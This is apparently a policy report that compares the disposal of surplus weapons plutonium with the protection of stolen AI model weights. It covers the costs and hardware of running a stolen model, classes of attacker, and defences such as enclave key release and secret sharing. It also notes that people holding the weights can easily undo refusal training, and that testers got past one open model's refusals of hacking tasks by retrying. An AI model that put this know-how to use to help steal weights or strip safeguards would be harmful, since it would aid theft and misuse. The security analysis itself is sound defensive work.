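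The NNSA eventually estimated that the plant would cost $17 billion to build, of which it had spent about $5 billion, and $800 million to $1 billion a year to run, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Budget Supports MOX Termination*. The Obama administration had tried since 2014 to suspend construction, but Congress refused each time, with South Carolina's delegation leading the resistance. The state's politicians said the plant was about 70% complete, according to Reuters' *Trump administration axes project to generate power from plutonium* (2018). That figure is hard to believe, because by the NNSA's figures less than a third of the construction money had been spent.

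Congress eventually allowed the department to stop the MOX programme if an alternative would cost less than about half as much as finishing it. According to ENR's *DOE Seeks to Halt MOX Construction, Convert Facility to Nuclear Weapons Plant*, the alternative also had to exist and the plutonium had to leave South Carolina. None of the conditions required the alternative to meet the spent fuel standard.

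Energy Secretary Rick Perry used this power in May 2018. He put the remaining cost of MOX at $49.4 billion and the cost of diluting and burying the same 34 tonnes at $19.9 billion, about 40% as much (Perry, 2018). A federal court in South Carolina blocked the decision in June, but an appeals court lifted the order, and the department ended the construction contract on 10 October (Department of Energy, 2019).

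The NNSA is now converting the unfinished building into a factory for new pits. It has budgeted $23.5 billion for the main building, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

### Diluting and burying it

The replacement, called dilute-and-dispose, begins like the MOX route. The Pantex plant in Texas ships its surplus pits to Los Alamos, where workers take them apart and turn the metal into oxide. The oxide then goes to Savannah River. Workers there blend it with an inert powder, whose composition is secret, until plutonium makes up less than 10% of the weight. The mixture is then at level D in the Energy Department's table, and no quantity of level D material falls in Category I.

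After measuring the mixture, staff pack it in drums and send it to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in a salt bed about 655 metres under New Mexico. When WIPP is full, its operators will seal it, and the salt will gradually close around the drums.

An independent review in 2018 estimated that disposing of the 34 tonnes would take until 2049. Los Alamos was the bottleneck. According to the National Academies, it was producing about 100 kilograms of oxide a year, and at that rate converting the 26.2 tonnes in pits would take 262 years. The NNSA planned to raise output to 1,500 kilograms a year by 2032, in the same building where Los Alamos was supposed to expand production of new pits.

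No one had run the whole process from start to finish, either. A separate Energy Department programme was already diluting plutonium at Savannah River, but by September 2019 it had processed only 52 kilograms and sent none of it to WIPP. The National Academies committee still judged the plan technically viable if the department dealt with these problems and with its dependence on a single repository, WIPP, which accidents had closed for a long period from 2014.

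The plan would also change what WIPP is for. Most of its waste is contaminated clothing, tools and debris. An ordinary drum holds about 14 grams of plutonium-239, while a drum of diluted plutonium would hold about 300 grams. If the government sent all 48.2 tonnes under consideration, WIPP would take in about 160,000 of these drums and hold roughly ten times as much plutonium as before. Senator Pete Domenici, who had helped bring WIPP to New Mexico, objected in 2002 to diluting weapons material simply to satisfy the site's rules.

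### Whether burial is good enough

Dilution and depth are the main barriers in this plan. The plutonium's isotopic mix remains weapons-grade, and nothing in the mixture gives off enough radiation to hinder a thief.

| Barrier | Spent MOX | Diluted plutonium at WIPP |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium content | Typically 2 to 3% | Under 10% |
| Isotopes | Changed in the reactor | Still weapons-grade |
| Radiation | Strong for decades | No useful barrier |
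| Plutonium in one item | About 5 to 20 kg | About 0.3 kg |
| Location | Pool, cask or repository | Salt bed, 655 metres down |

The small amount in each drum is an advantage, because 8 kilograms of plutonium would be spread over about 27 drums. But the powder mixture containing those 8 kilograms would weigh only a little over 80 kilograms, compared with about 800 kilograms for ordinary spent fuel containing the same amount.

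The 2020 committee concluded that diluted plutonium does not meet the spent fuel standard, which is consistent with the 1994 committee's view that chemical barriers alone could not be enough. Burying the diluted plutonium does not change this conclusion if the standard counts only barriers in the material itself.

The Energy Department claims only that dilution makes the plutonium "not recoverable without extensive reprocessing", which leaves open the possibility of recovery. The United States could dig up the drums and reprocess the contents, and WIPP's environmental rules require that removal remain possible after closure. The committee also warned that another state, or even a non-state group with enough mining expertise, might remove drums after closure without anyone noticing, because there were no plans for underground sensors.

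A non-state group would need a great deal of time and money to recover the buried plutonium, and material that is easier to get probably exists elsewhere. Burial therefore protects fairly well against theft once the drums are underground, but it gives other countries much less assurance that the United States will not take the plutonium back.

Russia made a similar objection. It wanted both countries to irradiate their plutonium in reactors, and President Vladimir Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016 after rejecting the American plan for burial, according to S&P Global's *US DOE negotiating with reactor developers to use surplus plutonium for fuel* (2026). Russia withdrew from the agreement in October 2025, according to CSIS's *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI*. The 2020 committee had already found that the agreement did not recognise dilution as a disposal method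 and that the department had not settled how international inspectors would verify it.

### Back to reactor fuel

The NNSA formally chose dilute-and-dispose for up to 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium in 2024. On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Energy Department to halt the programme, except for its legal obligations to South Carolina, and to offer surplus plutonium to industry for advanced reactor fuel. That exception may shrink, because the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) made funding depend on a further study of whether companies could use the plutonium held in South Carolina.

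An internal memo in July 2025 recommended giving industry 25 tonnes of surplus plutonium, according to Acharya's *DOE chooses companies for possible use of plutonium to fuel nuclear reactors* (2026). The public call for applications on 21 October offered 19.7 tonnes under the Surplus Plutonium Utilization Program and gave companies a month to apply. Nuclear News' *DOE selects five companies to negotiate receipt of surplus U.S. plutonium* (2026) breaks this down into 15.3 tonnes of oxide and 4.4 tonnes of metal.

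In April 2026 the Department of Energy chose Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear for talks about surplus plutonium, which began on 27 May. The companies would have to pay for designing, building, running and dismantling their processing plants, and submit security plans covering transport and storage (Department of Energy (2026)). The department would not tell S&P Global how much plutonium it might provide or when.

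The talks were still under way in late June, and neither the department nor the companies appear to have announced a final allocation since. Oklo and Standard Nuclear signed a memorandum that month to explore working together on recycled fuel, including surplus plutonium, but it gave them no material. In March the department decided to restart HB-Line, a plutonium processing facility at Savannah River that has been idle since 2018. *DOE's Office of Environmental Management Restarts One-of-a-Kind Facility in South Carolina* (2026) calls the decision the first step in a restart that will take several years.

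Opponents may take the programme to court. In September 2026 a South Carolina legal group, acting for two watchdog organisations and a local resident, demanded a new environmental review and said it would consider legal action if the department did not respond within 30 days. nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026) carries their statement.

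The law on reprocessing may change too. On 9 November the House of Representatives passed a bill that would take reprocessing plants out of the legal definition of a "production facility" if they do not separate plutonium from the other elements heavier than uranium (Headwaters Wire's *House passes bill excluding some spent fuel reprocessing from production facility definition* (2026)). The bill has not become law, and because it concerns spent fuel, it would not itself release any surplus plutonium.

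### The arguments over using it

Oklo and its European partner Newcleo call their plan "disposition through use". They say reactors would fission the plutonium and generate electricity from material the government had intended to throw away. The American Nuclear Society supports ending dilute-and-dispose, partly because dilution leaves plutonium more attractive than irradiation does and takes up space at WIPP that other waste may need. It adds that the collapse of the Russian agreement has removed the need to hurry.

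The Society is right about the final form. But the companies promise too much when they talk about consuming the plutonium, because a single pass through a reactor can leave most of it unconsumed. The end of the treaty removed a diplomatic deadline, but the plutonium is still as useful to a thief.

Supporters also say that reactor developers need the fuel. Oklo's chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, calls the fuel shortage "a key throttle" on new reactors and describes plutonium as a bridge until more enrichment plants open. Developers do want far more HALEU than the government can supply. But in November 2026 Oklo signed contracts for enough HALEU to run up to five of its reactors for several years, with deliveries starting in 2029 (Oklo (2026)). Plutonium fuel could easily arrive later than that, because the plant to make it still needs a site, a licence and a restarted government facility.

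In September 2025 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives John Garamendi and Donald Beyer, all Democrats, wrote to Trump that the plan raised "serious weapons proliferation concerns" and made little economic sense. Gardner reported for Reuters that Democratic lawmakers say the plutonium is enough for 2,000 bombs. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, 19.7 tonnes would make about 2,460, so the lawmakers' estimate is cautious.

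Their cost argument is weaker. They compare $20 billion for burial with $49 billion for processing, but these are close to Perry's 2018 figures for 34 tonnes, which had the government paying for everything, whereas companies are now supposed to pay for their own plants. Still, the old figures give a reason to doubt private budgets. Oklo's planned fuel centre in Tennessee, which would recycle spent fuel, is priced at $1.68 billion, about a tenth of what the NNSA expected the MOX plant to cost. If a company ran out of money halfway, the government might have to take back plutonium in a less convenient form or pay to finish the job.

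Critics also point out that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, sat on Oklo's board until February 2025. Daniel Speyer, who teaches nuclear power plant systems at New York University, said he was not convinced that start-ups could store plutonium properly (Kovac, 2026, *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*). The Energy Department says it will require binding safeguards, continuous monitoring and independent oversight.

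### The risk before the final form

The National Academies panel of 2000 wanted governments to consider the danger of handling and moving plutonium as well as the quality of the final form. The MOX route did worse when those dangers were counted than when it was judged only by the spent fuel it would produce. Edwin Lyman argued in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Energy Department Makes the Right Decision to Kill MOX Program* that the programme would have made the plutonium more vulnerable to theft, and that dilution would be "far safer and more secure".

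Dilution and MOX both begin by turning pits into oxide powder, so they carry the same risk at that stage. At Savannah River, dilution soon brings the plutonium concentration below 10%, and the drums then go to a single repository. A MOX plant has to handle tonnes of powder for years and send fresh fuel to commercial reactors, and the fuel has no radiation barrier until the reactors start using it.

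The new programme could extend this exposed period further. Up to five companies might receive plutonium, each with its own plant, staff and shipments. The United States also has no operating reactor built to run on plutonium fuel. Fast reactors such as Oklo's need a high concentration of fissile material, so their fresh fuel would probably contain too much plutonium to count as level D.

By the 1995 panel's measure, leaving 19.7 tonnes in separated form adds 19,700 kilogram-years of exposure every year. The halt is responsible for only part of this, because dilution would also have been slow. But 15.3 tonnes of the plutonium on offer is already oxide, and most of it could probably have gone to the blending line without waiting for Los Alamos.

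The department could avoid much of the added risk by keeping the plutonium in its guarded stores until a company has a licensed fuel plant and a reactor ready to load the fuel. Meanwhile, it could resume diluting any plutonium the companies are unlikely to use. Any plant that receives separated plutonium should have to meet the 1994 committee's stored weapons standard.

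## What a thief needs to use stolen AI model weights

An AI model's weights are the product of its training, so a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training and pays only for inference, which means running the trained model to get outputs. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words.

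The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, however, counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its time.

### From copying the file to running it

Stealing a weight file involves the same three stages as stealing plutonium (acquiring it, processing it and using it), but most of the difficulty is in acquiring the file. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, which RAND thinks makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. Their size still protects them less than bulk protects spent fuel, because a few terabytes fit on one ordinary hard drive.

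Stolen weights take little work to process unless the developer has encrypted the file or tied it to particular hardware. The thief has to know the model's architecture, meaning how the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because many employees need to know it and an engineer can remember it. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the file.

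The thief may also want to remove the model's safeguards, such as training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. People who have the weights can often undo this training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute. One open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by trying again. A developer can also monitor and ban its customers, but it can't do this to a thief who runs the model elsewhere.

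Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, calls the other things a thief needs "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights, in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. On the scale that the National Academies panel used for plutonium, they might rate roughly as follows:

| Need | Where a thief could get it | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The file's structure, the developer's code or its staff | Low to moderate |
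| Inference software | Free programs, adapted to the model | Low to moderate |
| Accelerator chips | Rental companies, dealers or an existing data centre | Low for a few copies, high for millions |
| Electricity | About 10 kilowatts for a server with eight chips | Low for a few copies, high for millions |
| Skilled staff | A few engineers who have run large models | Low to moderate |
| Tools that let the model browse, run code or work through long tasks | Public versions, or the developer's own if stolen | Low to moderate |

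Getting software to run a stolen model could be harder than the price of inference suggests. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (vLLM, 2026) announced that vLLM, a free inference program, could run the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 as soon as its weights came out. vLLM's engineers had written extensive optimisations for the model's unusual design, which its developer, Moonshot AI, had made public. Someone who stole a closed model with an equally unusual design would have to write such code without a public design to work from, or steal the developer's code as well.

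### Hardware for one copy

The chips must have enough memory to hold the weights:

Memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each is stored in one byte. A server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, 141 on each accelerator. The model fits on one server, but this leaves only 128 gigabytes for the text it is working on, so an operator might prefer two servers.

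Storing each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, cuts the requirement in half. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to another free inference program, lists one server with eight H200s for an earlier Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* describes a 4-bit version of the same model running on four of the newer B200 chips, at about 50 tokens per second for each user.

Even a model as large as Kimi K3 needs only one to four servers to run. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. It uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or blocks of weights, for each token, but the server needs fast access to all of them. NVIDIA's listed set-ups for it include one with 32 H200 GPUs and one with 16 of the newer GB300s. A small operator fitted the whole model into one server with eight B300s, according to Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*.

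### Hardware for thousands of copies

A server can answer many users at once from a single set of weights, so a thousand simultaneous copies do not need a thousand servers. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system that ran a trillion-parameter model on 128 H200s. According to Mooncake, the project behind the system, it produced 288,000 tokens per second, enough for about 5,760 copies at 50 tokens per second each.

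The rate of 2,250 tokens per second per chip is close to the 2,200 that vLLM reports for a DeepSeek model on the same kind of chip. But operators reach such rates by processing many requests at once, which slows each answer, so the estimate of 5,760 copies running at full speed is optimistic.

Long tasks need far more hardware, because the server has to hold in memory everything each copy has read and written. Umans found that sixteen B200s could hold about 150 sessions of Kimi K3 at 150,000 tokens each. At that rate, 5,000 copies would need about 530 chips. A million would need about 107,000, which would draw about 190 megawatts before cooling, as much power as a large data centre is supplied with. By comparison, a million short chats at the Kimi K2 rate would need about 22,000 H200s. These estimates come from different models and chips, so only their rough size is meaningful.

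A leading developer already has hardware on this scale. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the chips used to train a leading model could then run "millions" of copies of it.

### What a shortage of chips prevents

A shortage of chips would do little to stop someone who wants to run only a few copies of a model. AISI had models attempt a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with two Claude models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are the developers' advertised prices, and a thief with a half-idle server would pay more per token. Even at ten times the price, a run would cost less than $1,000.

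Running a stolen model at large scale is much harder to hide or improvise. A thief who wanted to defraud millions of people at once, or replace the staff of a large company, would need thousands of chips and a site with enough electricity to run them.

Training a successor to the stolen model is harder still. GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, and a single leading model might take millions by 2030. Small adjustments are much easier. In a 12-hour run, LMSYS (2026) raised Kimi K3's score on a mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7% by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. A thief could use similar methods to adapt a model to a particular crime.

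Low-enriched uranium is useless to terrorists because they have no enrichment plant. But running stolen weights requires a computer server, which companies rent out by the hour. A thief with no chips can also publish the weights for other people to run.

### What different attackers would gain

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their ability to steal weights, and does not put a price on what each would gain. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, lists typical budgets for the classes. The other columns here are inferences from the hardware figures:

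| Attacker | Budget for the theft | Likely use of the weights | Would scarce chips hinder it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Private use, or posting the file online | Somewhat for private use, not for posting |
| Professional hackers | Up to $10,000 | Small-scale crime or resale | Little |
| Crime syndicates, terrorists, insiders and industrial spies | Up to $1 million | Hacking, fraud or a shortcut for a rival company | Only on a large scale |
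| State agencies in ordinary operations | Up to $10 million | Espionage and cyberattacks | Little |
| The most capable states, as a top priority | Up to $1 billion | Catching up with the leading developer | Depends on the country's supply |

Scarce chips therefore hinder the most ambitious plans. They do least against criminals who want an unrestricted model for a few attacks, although good security has a better chance of keeping these criminals from stealing the weights. RAND concludes that once a malicious actor has the weights, the barrier to misusing them is low. This is true for someone running a few copies, but it is too broad a claim to cover a state that wants to run millions.

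### Export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which could make stolen weights less useful there. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that officials designed these controls to limit training, even though inference was becoming central to what AI can do. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, China faces a shortage of computing power for inference and deployment.

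David Feith argues in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the export controls on chips are working. He says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei, and thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their methods, enforcement has gaps and a grey market is growing. Washington has also begun to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the conditions are hard to audit once the chips arrive.

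Both sides can be right, because weaker chips mostly increase the number of chips needed. If a Huawei chip did an eighth of the work of a GB300, replacing the 16 GB300s in Nvidia's set-up for Kimi K3 would take about 128 Huawei chips, which a state could easily spare. Replacing 100,000 leading chips would take 800,000, which might well be impossible. Export controls therefore reduce what China could gain from deploying a stolen model on a mass scale, but they barely affect an intelligence agency's use of it.

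### Heavier inference

Newer models often produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, which moves some of the cost from training to inference. Toby Ord, of Oxford University, argues that this could make stolen weights less valuable, and gives a rough formula for the computing that a model uses over its lifetime:

C ≈ ND + P + dNI

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data and P the computing for later stages of training. The model answers d questions with I tokens each. A thief avoids ND and P but still has to pay dNI. Ord's rough numbers for a model like GPT-4 are a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Leaving out P, the formula gives these results:

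| Questions answered | Tokens per answer | Share of the computing that theft avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 99% |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 1% |

Making each answer a hundred times longer removes nearly all of the saving if the model answers ten billion questions, but hardly matters if it answers a million. Like a chip shortage, heavier inference therefore hinders a thief who wants to match a large company's output much more than one who wants a few difficult answers.

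Ord's argument also depends on training compute levelling off at about the scale of GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, though it labels the figure speculative. Developers can also use long reasoning during training to produce a model that needs less of it later. Stolen weights would then be worth more, because the owner's computers would already have done that reasoning.

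### The lead over free models

The ceiling in the spent fuel standard depends on what a thief could take instead, and a similar ceiling applies to AI. A stolen model is valuable only to the extent that it is better than what the thief could get without stealing, which is usually an open-weight model that anyone can download. In the extreme case, where the model itself is already public, RAND says there is no value in securing particular copies.

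AISI and Epoch AI have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI made the July 2026 measurement, and the others are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*:

| Published | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning from photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
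| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

There is no clear trend in how far free models lag behind. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025, while Epoch AI's average gap in general ability grew slightly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two free models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can already do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. Free models are also useful for attacks. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, which nobody needs to steal, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

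In these figures, the measured advantage for models that companies have already released is months, which makes one common warning look exaggerated. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that a rival who stole weights could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage.

An average lag can still hide a large difference in what models can do. In April 2026 AISI recorded some of its biggest jumps ever in hacking ability, in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it declined to predict whether open models would make similar jumps. A thief might also take an unreleased model, which could be further ahead. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and a theft would shorten that time. In Dean's scenario, China steals the best American model in early 2027, when its own models are about six months behind.

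### Learning from a rival's outputs

Companies can also narrow the gap by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, and developed their own models faster and more cheaply as a result. It also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

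China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The advisory contains at least one error. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025. The error is a reason for caution about the advisory's details, but it does not refute the main accusation.

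If the agencies are broadly right, distillation lowers the value of theft, since a rival can get part of a model's ability by asking it questions. Distillation is an imperfect substitute for theft because the rival still has to train a model of its own, which may fall short of the original. It also requires access to the original, so theft offers the most when a developer keeps a model entirely to itself and rivals cannot distil it.

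### How weights differ from nuclear material

A copied weight file is identical to the original, and copying it again costs almost nothing. A thief who uses 25 kilograms of HEU, roughly enough for one bomb, has none left to sell, but a thief with a weight file can use it, sell it to ten buyers and publish it as well. Police can weigh seized uranium to check that they have recovered all of it, but they can't tell from finding one stolen weight file whether other copies exist.

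Copying weights also leaves the original in place, so an inventory can't reveal the theft as it eventually can with HEU. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* suggests that only the victim is likely to notice a theft of weights, and the victim has to find it in records of who opened the file and where the data went. Moving all the weights to one site makes the other sites safe only if staff delete every copy left behind.

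Spent fuel becomes easier to steal over time as its radiation fades, whereas stolen weights lose their advantage as other developers catch up. A later RAND study of algorithmic insights found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Ord, who also counts improvements in hardware, estimates that the cost of matching a GPT-4-level model falls by a factor of about four each year, which means it halves about every six months.

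Delaying a thief is therefore much more useful for weights than for plutonium. If a model is six months ahead of the free alternatives and a thief needs three months to get it running, the thief loses half of that lead. Three months would make no difference to the plutonium in a fuel assembly. But weights do not decay, so a model that can help with a dangerous attack today will still be able to in ten years. By then others will probably have the same ability, and defenders will have had longer to prepare.

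## Withholding part of a model so that stolen weights do not run

A thief can run an ordinary weight file on rented servers. A developer can try to prevent this by making the file incomplete, so that it works only with something stored elsewhere. The missing piece can be a decryption key, a second set of numbers, some of the model's layers or a property of a particular chip.

These designs differ most in how hard it is for a thief to rebuild the missing piece. Guessing a modern encryption key is infeasible, but researchers have broken some lower-overhead schemes in minutes or seconds. Any of these designs would do little if one insider could take both the file and the missing piece, just as the can-in-canister form would do little if thieves could free the plutonium cans from the glass.

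### Encrypted weights and key release

Encryption protects a weight file well in storage, but current methods of computing on encrypted numbers are too slow for large models. Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), describe a system that decrypts the weights only inside an enclave, which is protected hardware whose memory even the server's operating system cannot read. It works in five steps:

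1. The owner encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary storage. A separate key service holds the key.
2. A server starts an enclave and copies the encrypted file into it.
3. The hardware measures the software in the enclave and signs a record of the result, called an attestation. The record includes a temporary public key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the software with the approved version. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it over.
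5. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model.

An intruder who copies the file from storage cannot run the copy. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers a design for running proprietary models on other companies' servers, also says that people who administer the servers, storage or network should not be able to read the weights or the keys through their normal controls. NVIDIA does not claim protection against a compromised administrator of the key service, faulty software inside the enclave, physical attacks, or side channels, which are clues such as timing that reveal what a chip is doing.

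Large models run on accelerator chips, so protecting the main processor is not enough. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed extending the protection to the accelerators. Each chip would have its own cryptographic identity and could prove that it was genuine, and the weights would stay encrypted until they were on the chip. Some of the hardware already existed. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor with an enclave mode, according to *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group. The main processor still needs an enclave because it handles the weights before passing them to the accelerator.

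### Who controls the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | Convenient, and may already support enclaves | Anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account, or the cloud company itself, can change the rules on who may decrypt |
| A machine that the model's owner runs | Keeps the rules out of the cloud company's hands | The owner has to build and defend it, and the key crosses an outside network |
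| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected hardware | Difficult to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

The cloud service is the easiest choice but protects least against insiders. An administrator who can both read the storage and edit the key service's rules can decrypt the model. A developer can reduce this risk by splitting these powers between different people and requiring a second person to approve rule changes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every use of the key and, for the riskiest models, keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. They interpret RAND's two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand state attackers, as effectively requiring the key to stay inside the enclave.

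Even a perfect key service cannot protect the weights if a readable copy exists elsewhere. Training normally leaves one, so the owner has to destroy it after encryption or train the model inside an enclave from the start. Readable backups have to be destroyed too. A hidden change to the enclave's software could also send the decrypted weights out, so all the parties need to be able to inspect the source code and rebuild the program to check that it matches the one the enclave runs. When the owner retires a flawed version, the key service must stop accepting it, or an attacker could run it again.

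A thief can also keep the encrypted file and hope for a breakthrough in codebreaking, an approach known as "harvest now, decrypt later". If the breakthrough takes years, the model will probably have little commercial value left, though it could still be dangerous.

### The point where the weights are readable

Low-enriched uranium can fuel a reactor without anyone turning it back into weapon material. Encrypted weights, by contrast, are unusable even to their owner until the hardware decrypts them, so every server running the model holds a readable copy. A company with thousands of accelerators has many such copies to defend. Still, encryption means a thief can get readable weights only from inside certain chips, rather than from any disk, backup or network link. This helps a lot against ordinary hackers, but less against a state that can tamper with the hardware or recruit someone who works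 beside it.

If the key service fails, the company can't load the model onto new or restarted servers, although servers that already hold the weights could keep running. If the key were lost for good, the company couldn't use the encrypted file either. Backup keys prevent this, but a thief could steal one of them instead. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't quantify the loss of speed, and they describe several parts of the engineering as challenging.

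Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer enclaves to cloud customers, and Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an encrypted model package that cannot run until it reaches verified hardware. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, two leading developers, appears to have announced that it already protects all its best models this way. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives weight security as one of two reasons for the work, but describes the company as "researching and building" the technology. OpenAI's job notice *Hardware Platform Security Architect US Remote* seeks someone to align partners' hardware with the company's cryptographic requirements. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* estimates a chance of about 70% that both companies will launch services of this kind by mid-2027.

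### Secret sharing across sites

Secret sharing splits a number into parts that are each random on their own. Suppose a weight is 7 and sums wrap around at 10, as on a dial numbered 0 to 9. The owner picks a random digit, say 4, and stores it at site A. Site B gets 3, because 4 + 3 = 7. A thief who steals only the 4 learns nothing about the weight, since B's share could be any digit and each would give a different weight. The same is true of a thief who steals only the 3. The owner repeats this for every weight, using a new random number each time and a dial with many more numbers.

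In this version, losing either site means losing the model. Adi Shamir's scheme of 1979 avoids that by letting any two of three sites recover the secret. The owner draws a line that starts at the secret and has a random slope. If the secret is 7, the slope is 4 and sums wrap around at 11, the line is:

share at site x = 7 + 4x

Sites 1, 2 and 3 receive 0, 4 and 8. Any two of these points determine the line, which has the value 7 at x = 0. A single point fits one line from each of the 11 possible starting values, so it doesn't help identify the right one. Owners can choose other thresholds, such as three sites out of five, and fewer shares than the threshold reveal nothing.

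Unlike encryption, this protection does not rely on a code that someone might later break. Sites can also replace their shares periodically. In the first example, A could add 2 and B could subtract 2, giving 6 and 1. If both sites then deleted their old shares, a thief who had stolen A's old 4 and later stole B's new 1 would get 5 instead of 7.

Each share is as large as the original, so two shares of a 1.4-terabyte model such as Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes. An owner can avoid this by encrypting the weights and splitting only the key into shares, since a key is typically 32 bytes long. This needs little extra storage and makes a good backup for a key service, but the weights are then only as safe as the encryption.

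Running the model is harder. Sites can multiply and add without combining their shares. To multiply the secret 7 by an input of 2, A computes 2 × 4 = 8 and B computes 2 × 3 = 6. The results add up to 14, which is 4 on the dial, the same as 2 × 7. But a model also has steps that the sites cannot compute separately, and for these they have to exchange messages throughout the calculation. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) describes such methods as still impractical for wide adoption. Until that changes, someone has to combine the shares to run the model, and an insider where that happens may be able to take the whole model.

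### Keeping some layers in protected hardware

Storing a model's layers in different places is similar to secret sharing but protects the model much less. Each part still contains actual weights, and the layers a thief can read hold most of what the model has learned.

Engineers developed this approach for models on phones and other devices that customers control. Many such devices have an enclave only on the main processor, where a whole model can run up to 50 times slower. Keeping a few layers in the enclave and running the rest on the graphics processor is much faster. Designers had assumed that the exposed layers would be of little use to a thief.

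Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *No Privacy Left Outside*. They sorted ten published systems into five types, such as those that hide the last layers, the first layers or the largest weights, and attacked one system of each type. Their attacker could download a similar public model and query the protected one, with fewer queries than 1% of the number of examples in its training data. The main tests covered three image-recognition models on four image datasets.

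On average, the stolen copies were between 3.76 and 4.28 times as accurate as copies made when the enclave hid the entire model. With no protection at all, the figure was also 4.28. For one model, ResNet18, on a common set of pictures, the results were:

| Protection | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.9% |
| The five partial methods | 87.6 to 93.9% |
| Whole model in the enclave | 19.9% |

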